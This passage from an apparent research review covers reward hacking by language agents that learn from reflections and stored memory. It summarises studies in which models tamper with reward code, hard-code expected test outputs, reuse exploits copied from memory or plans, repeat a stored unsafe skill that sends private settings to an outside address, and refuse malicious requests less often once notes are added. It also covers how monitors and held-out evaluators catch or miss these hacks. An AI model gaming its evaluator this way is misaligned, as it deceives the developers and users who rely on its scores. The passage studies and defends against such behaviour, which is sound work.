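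In a harder task, the models could tamper with the code that computed their reward. Reflection alone never led them to do this, but GPT-4o-mini did it in rare cases after the researchers changed its weights by fine-tuning it on successful attempts from the easier tasks.

The honest answer always scored badly, so the high rates don't show how often an agent would game a task it could do honestly. Each run also ended at the first success, so the results show how readily an agent finds a gaming strategy through reflection, but not whether it would keep using that strategy. The prompt may also have encouraged the models to think about their scores, since it told them that they were in reinforcement learning and where to find the code for their environment.

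### Why the two studies disagree about stronger models

In the essay study, the gap between the model's scores and human scores was smaller for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, but stronger models gamed the checklist task more often and after fewer reflections. The gap likely narrows because a stronger model is better at recognising and writing a good essay. A stronger model is probably also better at finding other ways to succeed when honest work can't.

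Two benchmarks for coding agents fit this explanation. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features. For example, a database might pass separate tests for joining and grouping tables, then fail when a query did both. A correct program would pass all of the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) instead changed tests to contradict the written instructions and told agents to follow the instructions, so an agent could pass the tests only by disobeying.

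| Study | Can honest work score well? | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Essay revision | Yes | Smaller gap |
| *SpecBench* | Yes | Smaller gap |
| Checklist task | No | More gaming |
| *ImpossibleBench* | No | More gaming in general |

The pattern has exceptions. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The smaller gaps in *SpecBench* also partly reflect skill, because a weak model may try to build a whole database without cheating and fail. Deliberate exploits were rare in that study, and most gaps came from features that didn't work together.

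Models seem to hack more on harder tasks, even when an honest solution exists. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted detectable shortcuts in word games and puzzles, and most models used them more often as the games got harder. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) found that models that almost never exploited ordinary tasks did so more often on harder versions. A model that seems safe on easy tasks may therefore hack after several failures on a hard one.

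### Newer models under repeated feedback

Repeated feedback increases reward hacking, though the effect varies widely in size. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing up to ten submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%, and the success rate on the unaltered tasks from 80% to 83%. Letting models stop and ask for human help reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

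A much longer series produced a larger change. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), an earlier study by the *SpecBench* team, gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 100 steps to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The visible score measured each program alone, and the hidden score measured how fast a whole model trained with that program. The gap between the two success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

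Some of this gap may not come from gaming. If a program takes up 2% of the training time, even a large, legitimate improvement to it barely changes the total training time. But a search can also discard legitimate work. In one *SpecBench* run, an agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a program that just stored the expected results, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Because the search used only the visible score, it kept the second program.

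An agent that writes its own tests can keep a perfect score on them even when its work is very poor. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten rounds to improve programs that play Atari games, and let them rewrite both the program and its tests in every round. The table shows the final results for GPT-5.5.

| Game | Random play | Human player | GPT-5.5's program | Score on its own tests |
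|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 7.4 | 100% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −21.0 | 100% |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Space Invaders | 148.0 | 1,668.7 | 271.8 | 100% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 6,951.6 | 879.0 | 100% |

In Pong and Seaquest, the program did worse than random play. As with other self-written tests, a false pass doesn't require deliberate cheating. Weaker models tended to overwrite strategies that had worked. Stronger models were more stable but still misjudged how their programs would do in the hidden evaluation.

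Feedback can also change how a model understands its task. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each of 184 programming problems and showed the model one failed test at a time. The models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, often followed the faulty tests, as the agent with the median program did. Obvious shortcuts such as hard-coding an answer were relatively rare. For most models, 40% to 70% of errors were "semantic drift", where the revised program violates the original instructions or solves a different problem. GPT-5 often reversed such a change when a correct test failed later, whereas Claude's errors more often accumulated.

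Semantic drift is similar to a change of objective within a single task, although the change may come from a sincere attempt to correct an earlier reading of what the user wants.

### Sign one: a held-out evaluator diverges

A held-out evaluator measures the same requirements as the visible one, but the agent never sees its tests or results. Let $v_t$ be the visible score on attempt $t$ and $h_t$ the held-out score. The gap is

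$$G_t = v_t - h_t.$$

A constant gap may mean only that the held-out tests are harder. A growing gap is more suspicious, especially if $h_t$ is flat or falling. For example, if the visible score rises from 60% to 90% while the held-out score moves from 55% to 57%, the gap grows from 5 points to 33.

Guo and colleagues explain why evidence that the agent can see may not be enough. Suppose a check has to accept good revisions and reject bad ones. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that it rejects a good revision and $\beta$ the probability that it accepts a bad one. If the check uses only evidence visible to the agent, then

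$$\alpha + \beta \geq 1 - \mathrm{TV},$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently good and bad revisions look in that evidence. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they are always distinguishable. With a distance of 0.2, a check that rejects only 10% of good revisions must accept at least 70% of bad ones. Making the check stricter doesn't remove this limit, but new evidence can.

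In their experiments, a hidden check that blocked clear declines and returned only "accept" or "reject" raised GPT-5.5's average score on Breakout from 7.4 to 15.2. When the agent could also see the check's scores, the average was 8.3. Revealing the scores mattered much less for most of the other models, and each average comes from only three runs. Still, hiding the scores requires no extra work.

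When a model judges text, a fresh copy of the judge that sees only the latest draft can serve as a simple held-out evaluator. In the essay study, the fresh copy's scores tracked the human scores, though a fresh copy still has the model's general biases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that raised its score from a model judge by changing its wording, while its precision at finding defects stayed the same. An independent count of correctly identified defects reveals this, but another reading by the same judge might not.

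That work also describes a benchmark that accidentally included a case no agent could pass without cheating. Agents that had found stored answers passed it. A developer can include such a case deliberately and treat a pass as a warning.

A falling held-out score doesn't prove that the agent is optimizing for the visible one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had a model convert images of tables into web markup and revise the result seven times using a judge's comments. On 476 financial tables, average accuracy fell from 0.792 to 0.772. Kim then removed the judge's comments and just asked the model to improve its work. On the 99 tables that both versions completed, accuracy fell by the same amount with or without the comments, so repeated rewriting had damaged the tables regardless of what the judge wrote.

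A developer therefore needs a comparison series with the same number of revisions but no specific feedback. The first attempt is also a useful baseline, because some models favour the visible score from the start. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini in a small grid world without training it there. The model averaged 28.1 points on the visible reward and 13.4 on a hidden one that also counted safety, although the prompt hadn't explained the goal.

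Held-out tests can miss gaming as well. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that in clear cases they caught little that a model judge missed. They can also omit the same kinds of cases as the visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6, under human supervision, wrote a compiler that passed a suite of more than 900 programs but accepted many invalid programs. The suite checked only valid programs, so holding back some of its tests wouldn't have revealed the problem. *SpecBench* found it with separate tests that included invalid code.

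### Sign two: reflections discuss the scorer

The other sign is in the agent's notes. Suppose an agent has to total last month's sales after refunds and keeps failing. It might write any of these reflections:

| Reflection | Subject | Would it still help with a different evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| "I forgot to subtract the refunds." | The task | Yes |
| "The checker expects two decimal places." | The scorer | Perhaps, if the user wants that format |
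| "The checker doesn't compare the total with the records, so any plausible figure will pass." | The scorer | No |

A reflection suggests reward hacking if the change it proposes would not benefit the user under a different evaluator. The third reflection meets this criterion even if the agent never acts on it. A mention of the evaluator isn't enough, because a failed test is often the best evidence the agent has.

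*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses model judges to rate separately how much an agent's reasoning assesses whether the solution meets the intended task, how much it predicts what the evaluator will accept, and whether it identifies a way to exploit the difference. In one of the paper's environments, visible hacking did not appear until the model also showed a measurable tendency to reason about the evaluator. The models were trained with reinforcement learning, so this result may not hold for an agent with frozen weights. But a developer could rate successive reflections in the same way and watch for a shift from the first kind of reasoning to the other two.

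Reading the notes won't catch every hack. In Thaman's single-attempt tests, 28% of hacking episodes included no explicit rationale in the model's reasoning, and the rationales in the other 72% often presented the exploit as ordinary problem-solving. In *ImpossibleBench*, model-based monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short programming problems but only 42% to 65% on larger software projects.

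Semantic drift is especially easy to miss because the reflections still seem to be about the user's task, even though the task they describe has changed. To catch it, a reviewer can compare each reflection's description of the goal with the original instruction and look for missing or changed conditions.

If the held-out score falls and the reflections describe a weakness in the scorer, the agent is probably gaming it. If the score falls but the reflections are about the task, the cause could be semantic drift, damage from rewriting or a lack of skill. If the reflections describe a weakness but the held-out score keeps rising, the agent may not have used it yet. The reflection describing the weakness is still worth removing before the next trial.

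Asking the agent to look for these signs is unreliable. In the 100-step study, some agents occasionally reviewed their own progress for signs of reward hacking, and the software added any warning to later prompts. The table shows how often the visible score improved while the hidden one did not, averaged across the three models. The second column covers 43 tasks for graphics chips, and the third covers ten problems such as scheduling and packing.

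| When the agent reviewed its progress | Graphics chips | Scheduling and packing |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| When the visible score reached a new best | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing after 15% of steps seemed to help on the first set of tasks, but reviewing slightly more or less often did not, and such a narrow optimum has no obvious explanation. Reviewing after each new best score gave the best result on one set and the worst on the other. The visible score remained the target despite the reviews, so an agent that noticed a problem still had a reason to continue.

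## Testing whether a shortcut carries over to the next task

The agent that kept failing to total last month's sales might write, "The checker doesn't compare the total with the records, so any plausible figure will pass." Suppose the software stores that reflection as a lesson. A week later, a user asks the agent how much the company owes a customer, and an accountant will check the answer against the receipts. If the agent makes up a plausible figure, the shortcut has carried over to a task where it no longer works.

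To show that a note carries a shortcut over to the next task, an experiment would need an agent that finds the shortcut and writes the note itself. The agent would then have to attempt a different kind of task, with an evaluator that doesn't reward the shortcut. It would need to do so both with and without the note, because some models take shortcuts even when nothing in memory suggests them. Each experiment so far has only some of these features. The agents' memories in these experiments held records of which actions earned high ratings, examples of past work, saved procedures or written advice.

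### Records of high ratings

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 histories written by hand, ten each for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each history describes three past interactions that succeeded and three that failed. The agent then receives a new request.

In one case, a customer asks about a shop's exchange policy. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a history in which refunds succeed 99.5% of the time and explanations of policy only 2% of the time. In that history, an earlier customer asked about returns, got a refund without requesting one and gave a rating of 99 out of 100. The model then refunds the new customer's latest order.

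Shao and colleagues call this deployment-time reward hacking. They report that leading models acted against the interests of users or businesses in more than 60% of cases, but the rate varied widely between models. The table shows the number of unsafe responses in one of the three runs, with ten cases in each field.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
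| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |

The models resisted the histories most often in finance, where some requests were plainly illegal. One user wanted to steal from a grandmother's retirement account and invest the money in a cryptocurrency. Claude Sonnet 4 refused, pointing out that the successful investors in its history had used their own money, a difference that made their results irrelevant to the new case.

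No model gave an unsafe response without a history. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the judge had to decide whether memory had led the assistant to an inappropriate decision, and an agent without memory could hardly fail that test. Still, a model seems very unlikely to refund an order in reply to a question about exchanges unless something in its context prompted it to.

But the histories only showed the agents an easy way to reach a goal the prompt had already set. In the printed examples, the prompt defines success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, whether or not the agent has any memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro justified the refund by calling a successful interaction its "primary directive".

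Shao and colleagues also let an agent build up its own history. Qwen2.5-72B played both the customers and the service agent for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, when unsafe responses suddenly became much more common. Shortly before that, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating.

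A single rewarded mistake may therefore be enough to change later decisions. Rerunning the simulation without that entry would show whether it caused the change. It is also unclear how the customers chose their ratings, because the evaluator prompt printed with the simulation is for a different scenario, in which a customer rewards a salesperson for lying about a drone.

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison in *MemEvoBench*. They asked models three related questions in a row on topics such as health, money and privacy, and added each answer to a memory that already contained some misleading entries. In one condition, they also added feedback from a simulated user who praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious advice. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers across 108 cases.

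| Model | Feedback in memory | First question | Second question | Third question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 49 | 67 | 59 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 49 | 73 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 67 | 55 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 66 | 72 | 80 |

The two conditions gave nearly identical results on the first question, before any feedback existed, and then diverged. Both used the same questions, so the stored feedback probably caused the difference. However, each new question was a variation on the last, and the same simulated user rewarded the same kind of advice throughout.

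### Stored examples

An agent can also repeat a shortcut because it has a record of using it. Roth and colleagues had models play ten games of Wordle in a row with the full history in context, and hid a file containing the answer among the files the models could open. They ran the series 20 times each with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models often played several games before first reading the file, but once a model had read it, it almost always did so again. Two other models never read it.

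All the runs of one model began the same way, so the history is probably why some of them went on to hack repeatedly. But the history contained both the location of the file and a precedent for using it. The location alone might explain the repetition, because the model no longer had to search for the answer. A run whose history included the location but no record of the model opening the file would separate these explanations. The experiment also kept the game and the shortcut the same, so it shows that the shortcut persisted but doesn't test whether it carries over to a new task.

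Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, changed the task but kept the grader. They first trained a small Qwen model and a small Gemma model in a setting where flawed tests could be exploited. The Qwen model learned to tamper with the reporting of test results, and the Gemma model learned to cut the tests short. They then showed code from these models to other models that had not had this training.

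The code solved other programming problems, and the prompt described it as previous solutions that had passed the automated grader. An attempt counted as a hack only if it contained a known exploit, passed the flawed tests and failed a stricter set. In a separate experiment, a trained model and an untrained one attempted the same new problem in each of 12 rounds. The software recorded their code and its test results in a shared memory, which the untrained model could read in later rounds.

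The table shows the percentage of the untrained models' attempts that were hacks.

| Model | Ten examples from Qwen | Memory shared with Qwen | Memory shared with Gemma | Memory shared with a later model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 28.7 | 13.0 | 38.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 14.0 | 0.3 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 16.0 | 19.7 | 61.3 |
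| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 11.1 | 2.0 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.4 | 5.7 | 1.1 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Five other open models stayed below 1% in every column. When the examples came from partly trained versions of the Qwen and Gemma models, which rarely hacked, the hack rate was at most 2.1% of attempts, so the exploits in the examples, and not just the prompt, must have caused most of the copying.

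Ability alone doesn't explain the spread between models. A weak model may fail to understand or reproduce an exploit, but GPT-5.5 could presumably do both. The form of the exploit also matters. With ten examples from the Gemma model, no model hacked in more than 19.1% of attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model's exploit looked like ordinary testing code that a programmer might reuse, while the Gemma model's looked out of place.

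A low hack rate on the first attempt can be misleading. When an attempt failed, the researchers let the model revise it for up to eight rounds, with the test output in view and the examples still in context. After seeing ten of the Qwen model's examples, GPT-5.5 produced a hack on 24.9% of the problems it had failed at first, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 19.2%. A stored shortcut may have no visible effect until honest attempts fail, which is when a Reflexion loop keeps going.

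### When a copied shortcut spreads

Hu and colleagues also tested whether a shortcut could outlast the model that introduced it. A model read the trained model's code and then wrote its own solutions. A fresh copy read those solutions and wrote new ones, and the process continued for six generations. The software gave the next copy any solution that passed the flawed tests.

Let $x_t$ be the share of hacks among the passing solutions in generation $t$, and $k$ the number of examples that the model reads before each attempt. Let $\theta_1$ be the probability that it hacks after seeing exactly one hacked example, and $u_0$ the probability that it passes when it sees none. If hacks are rare, about $kx_t$ of the attempts follow a hacked example, and the share in the next generation is roughly

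$$x_{t+1} \approx \frac{k\theta_1}{u_0}\,x_t.$$

The hack spreads if the fraction is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Suppose a model reads five examples and, when only one is a hack, copies it 4% of the time. If the model solves half the problems honestly, the fraction is $5 \times 0.04 / 0.5 = 0.4$, and hacks die out. If it solves only a tenth of them honestly, the fraction is 2, and hacks double with each generation. The copying rate is the same in both cases, but in the second the model produces fewer honest solutions to dilute the hacks.

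In the experiments, hacks usually became diluted on the full set of problems but often survived on problems the model failed at least half the time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on these hard problems, the estimated fraction was 3.4 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3) when the hacked example included comments justifying the exploit, and below 1 when it did not.

The justifications became more common and more persuasive over the generations, although nobody had asked for them. This is probably because models copied code more readily when it came with a convincing justification. The last column of the table above shows the effect of sharing a memory with a sixth-generation Gemini 3.1 Pro model. Its exploit originally came from the Gemma model, but Qwen3-235B adopted it about three times as often.

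To check the formula, the researchers mixed known correct solutions into the pool and predicted that hacks would die out once these solutions made up about 53% of the candidates. The hacks spread when no correct solutions were added, persisted when they made up 36% of the candidates, and declined at 53% and 69%.

The same rule should apply to a single agent that stores every passing attempt and picks examples from them at random. Its first shortcut would be most likely to spread if it worked mainly on hard tasks.

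### Saved procedures

In all these coding experiments, the shortcut still fooled the grader on the next problem, so reusing it helped an agent pass the tests. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined later tasks in which the stored behaviour served no purpose for the user.

One study looked at skills, which are saved instructions for recurring jobs. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to add a project step that sends private settings to an outside address, and to save this as the standard setup. The agent's software writes a skill that includes the step. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard setup on a fresh copy of the project, and the agent adds the harmful step again. Without the skill, it handles the same request safely.

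The researchers built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Groups of three malicious requests alternated with groups of three related harmless ones, and each sequence ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. They erased everything except the skills between tasks, so any effect of earlier tasks had to come through them. They tested 21 combinations of agent software and skill-writing method, all with MiniMax-M2.7 as the backbone model.

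| Stage | Combinations out of 21 |
|---|---|
| The software wrote an unsafe skill | 21 |
| The agent retrieved one in the new session | 19 |
| The agent caused harm in the new session | 15 |

On average, agents caused harm on 13.1% of the tasks in the new session. When the researchers replaced the malicious requests with harmless ones, the figure fell to 1.5%. Among the skill-writing methods, EvoSkill led to harm on 25.3% to 30.7% of new-session tasks, depending on the agent, while SkillOpt led to none. With one agent, SkillOpt wrote extremely general unsafe skills, but the agent never retrieved them.

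The developer could not have relied on an improving success rate to rule out harm. The useful steps and the harmful one were in the same document, and in 12 of the 15 combinations that caused harm, the agent also completed more of the harmless tasks than it did without skills.

In two combinations that the researchers examined more closely, just three malicious tasks raised the rate of harm in the new session from 16.0% to 35.3%, and six more raised it to 41.3%. The 16.0% rate without malicious tasks is much higher than the 1.5% in the larger comparison, so the size of the increase is less certain than its direction.

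A user told these agents what to do, so they didn't discover a shortcut themselves. Mao and colleagues also chose patterns that had already produced unsafe skills or harmful reuse in preliminary tests, so the results show what can happen in vulnerable situations, not how often it happens in normal use. The later tasks also involved the same kinds of tools as the earlier ones. Still, the experiment confirms that an agent can carry out an earlier user's request for a new user who never made it, which was the concern raised by the stored instruction to delete holiday photos after compressing them.

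This can happen without a malicious user. In one of Shao and colleagues' hand-designed examples, a user asks an agent to make the settings folder of a test system identical to that of a development system. The agent writes a tool for this and saves it. The user then asks it to update one settings file on the live system, and the agent reuses the tool. The tool would have copied the new file but deleted all the other settings, because it was written to make two folders match. The agent could make this mistake while still trying to do what the user asked, because it treated the tool as suitable for copying files.

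### Written plans and advice

Experiments with written text are more relevant to Reflexion-style agents than experiments with copied code. Hu and colleagues had their trained models write plans for untrained models to carry out. In these plans, the trained models recommended exploits they had learned while writing code.

The table shows the percentage of problems on which the untrained model submitted at least one hack while following the Qwen model's plans. With an untrained planner, the figure never exceeded 1.0%.

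| Model writing the code | One attempt | Code revised after test results | Code and plan revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.0 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 12.9 | 17.4 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.0 | 21.5 | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3 | 20.2 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.7 | 15.1 | 15.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2 | 12.9 | 13.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

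Plans from the Gemma model had less effect, reaching at most 6.1%.

Models that ignored a shortcut in one form sometimes followed it in another. Llama-3.3-70B never hacked after reading ten of the Qwen model's code examples, but it hacked on 16.0% of problems after reading a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 hacked on 84.9% of problems after reading examples and 6.4% after reading a plan. The comparison is rough because not every plan recommended a hack, but it suggests that testing only one form of memory could miss a model's weakness.

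A plan of this kind is more like a reflection than a lesson, because the planner wrote it for the problem at hand. The shortcut also came from the planner's training rather than from reflection on a failed attempt.

Shao and colleagues had an agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B distill general strategies from its own work over three rounds of fixing ordinary software problems. They then gave the model 160 requests for malicious programs, with and without these notes. With the notes, refusals fell from 159 (99.4%) to 87 (54.4%), and the number of requests it fully carried out rose from one to 33.

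The notes came from harmless tasks very different from these. But adding the notes also changed the prompt, which had otherwise described the model only as a helpful coding assistant. The new prompt included an instruction to learn from previous successes and use them to help complete the current task. That instruction might discourage refusals whatever the notes contain. Running the same prompt with irrelevant notes would show how much their content mattered.

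Raw records had a similar effect in a smaller model. After Qwen2.5-72B stored its attempts at ordinary programming exercises, its refusal rate on the same requests fell from 46.3% to 11.9%. Memory seems to have led both models to accept some tasks they would otherwise have refused. Neither result involves a shortcut or a shifted objective in the sense used here, because both models did what the current user asked.

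Xie and colleagues tested advice that others had written. Claude Opus 4.5 generated a mixture of accurate and misleading entries in the form of personal notes, forum posts and past conversations, and people reviewed them. One kind of misleading entry treats one-time permission from a user as permanent. The table compares unsafe responses with and without the memory, before any feedback from the simulated user. The workflow tasks involved tools such as email, and their memory held records of past actions.

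| Tasks | Model | Without memory, first round | With memory, first round | Without memory, third round | With memory, third round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.3% | 67.0% | 21.2% | 55.0% |
| Questions | Qwen3-32B | 50.5% | 85.2% | 66.7% | 89.8% |
| Questions | Qwen3-Next-80B | 42.6% | 84.2% | 64.8% | 79.6% |
| Workflows | Qwen3-32B | 78.3% | 77.1% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
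| Workflows | Qwen3-Next-80B | 77.1% | 78.3% | 88.0% | 84.3% |

Misleading advice clearly made the answers to questions worse. The workflow results don't show that it did harm, because the two models did about as badly without any memory. Their results without memory also worsened from the first round to the third, so the later tasks were probably harder. Without this comparison, it could easily look as if an agent's own memory was gradually corrupting it.

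### What carries over

The experiments differ in who wrote the memory, how similar the next task was to the old one, and whether the stored behaviour still scored well.

| Experiment | Who produced the memory | Next task | Did the behaviour still score well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, ratings | The researchers | A new request to the same service | Yes |
| Xie and colleagues, feedback | The agent, other models and a simulated user | A related question | Yes |
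| Roth and colleagues, Wordle | The agent | The same game | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues, code | Another model, and in shared memory also the agent | A different problem with the same grader | Yes |
| Mao and colleagues, skills | The agent's software, after malicious requests | A related harmless task | No |
| Shao and colleagues, coding notes | The agent | Requests for malicious programs | The notes came from ordinary repairs |

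The evidence that shortcuts carry over is strongest for stored examples. Models copy a shortcut from one problem to another, sometimes in most of their attempts, as long as the grader has the same weakness. This shows that memory can supply a method of cheating, but not that the agent would keep using the method after it stopped working.

Saved procedures can also carry an unwanted action into a task where nobody requests or rewards it. In the clearest experiment, however, the action began as a user's instruction rather than as a way to fool an evaluator. The evidence on written advice is more mixed. Plans can spread a shortcut, and misleading entries can make answers less safe, but models other than the agent wrote those plans and entries.

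None of these studies has an agent write its own reflection about a shortcut and then apply it to a different kind of task. The earlier checklist experiment came closest, but each run covered only one task. Agents might ignore such a reflection, as they seem to ignore many condensed lessons. But they have followed bad advice when it was specific, as "any plausible figure will pass" is.

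## Deciding whether the objective lies in the evaluator, the memory or the model

Suppose the agent that stored the note about the sales checker does make up a figure for the customer's account. The aim behind that figure could come from any of three places:

- **The evaluator** sets the objective, and memory is only something the agent adjusts to score better.
- **The memory** can hold an objective of its own once it outlives the evaluator that shaped it.
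- **The model** has a tendency from training, such as pleasing graders, and notes only supply information for acting on it.

The answer affects the repair. A developer might need better tests, a cleaner memory or a differently trained model.

### The case for the evaluator

Shinn and colleagues describe Reflexion as a way to do policy optimisation in natural language. If $r(\tau)$ is the evaluator's score for a trajectory $\tau$, the loop is looking for the memory

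$$M^{*} = \arg\max_{M}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\theta, M}}\big[r(\tau)\big].$$

The objective is $r$, and $M$ is a parameter, like the weights in ordinary training. The loop doesn't solve this equation exactly, because the agent only guesses at better notes. Shinn and colleagues warn that the loop can get stuck on a policy that beats similar ones but isn't the best.

*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes agents that rewrite their own prompts and code in much the same way. These agents can change how they pursue an objective, but an outside score determines which changes they keep.

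The best argument for placing the objective in the evaluator is that many bad notes start with a bad test, as in the median program example, where a better test would have led to a better reflection. But this argument holds only while the agent keeps receiving scores. When the agent reads the sales note a week later, the old checker is no longer running, and the accountant won't see the answer until afterwards. The old evaluator then affects the agent only through that note.

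In a toy simulation, Shkolnikov had small controllers steer a simulated body towards food, then swapped the meaning of the left and right food sensors. Controllers that could no longer adapt steered away from the food, while a population that was still adapting found a new mapping. The simulation involved no language model, but a store of old lessons that no longer receives scores resembles the frozen controllers.

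### What a process selects for and what its product pursues

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between a base objective and a mesa-objective. The base objective is the criterion that training uses to select a model. The mesa-objective is the criterion that the resulting model uses to choose between its own possible outputs, if it makes such choices at all. Many products of selection don't make such choices. For example, a designer selects a bottle cap for its ability to hold water in, but the cap has no objective of its own.

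The two objectives can differ without anyone noticing. Suppose an agent learns to reach the doors in a series of mazes, and all the doors are red. Training rewards reaching a door, but an agent that aims for red things would do equally well. In a maze with a blue door and a red chair, that agent would go to the chair instead of the door. Hubinger and colleagues point out that once training is over, the agent's output depends on whatever the agent learned and no longer on the base objective.

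*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a test of behaviour. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system in a new situation can still achieve the intended goal, but its behaviour fits a different one. The system needn't desire that other goal or represent it internally. In one example, an agent in a simulated world learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always went in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could see its reward growing more negative. An agent that got stuck would not count, because it would have lost the ability to achieve the intended goal.

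A wrong goal can also come from a wrong evaluator. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this goal misspecification and notes that it can occur together with misgeneralisation. A stored shortcut could involve both if it passes because of a gap in the tests, and the agent then reuses it because of the stored lesson in a task whose evaluator has no such gap.

### How far the comparison extends to text memory

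The closest precedent for text memory is an experiment in which Shah and colleagues changed no weights. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as $j + o - 6$. In each example, the model asked for the values of exactly two unknowns and then answered. Gopher correctly handled new expressions with one or three unknowns. But when the expression was $6 + 2$, it asked "What's 6?", although its prompt included an instruction to answer once it had all the values.

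Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralised goal as asking at least one question before answering. Ten examples in the context were enough to produce this behaviour, so stored trajectories could plausibly do the same. The behaviour is also consistent with a habit of copying the examples' format.

A stored note can also outlast the evaluator that led to it, as a learned objective outlasts training. As in training, the evaluator scores only what the agent does, so it can't distinguish between two notes that lead to the same actions.

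A stored self-critique differs from a mesa-optimiser in two ways. A mesa-optimiser, as Hubinger and colleagues use the term, searches through possible plans for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. A note can state an objective, but the model has to do the searching. Selection on notes is also much weaker than selection on weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly according to the score, while a Reflexion agent may write a note after one failure and never find out whether it helped. An aim in such a note may therefore reflect the model's choice of words more than any pressure from the evaluator.

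The biggest difference is that a language agent receives its new task in words, whereas nobody tells the agent in the maze to find a door. The language agent can therefore compare an old note with the current request and notice that they conflict, although it lacks the separate goal formulas that CHEF had.

Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish between building an objective into a system through training and letting the system learn about that objective from its inputs. In the second case, the system may treat the objective as a fact about the world without adopting it. A language agent's assigned task arrives as input, however, so a sentence can set an aim without any change to the weights. Stored notes are also input, so although the distinction seems to favour the model as the source of the aim, a note could be the source instead. This possibility was remote in 2019, when the same paper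 called a network that stores its state from one episode to the next "completely hypothetical".

### A fact, a procedure and an aim

Suppose an agent has to write a function that converts Roman numerals into ordinary numbers. The tests check only IV, XII and XC. The agent writes a program that recognises those three inputs and nothing else, and it passes. It might then store any of these lessons:

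- **Fact:** "The tests check three inputs."
- **Procedure:** "Write code for those inputs."
- **Aim:** "Passing the tests is what counts."

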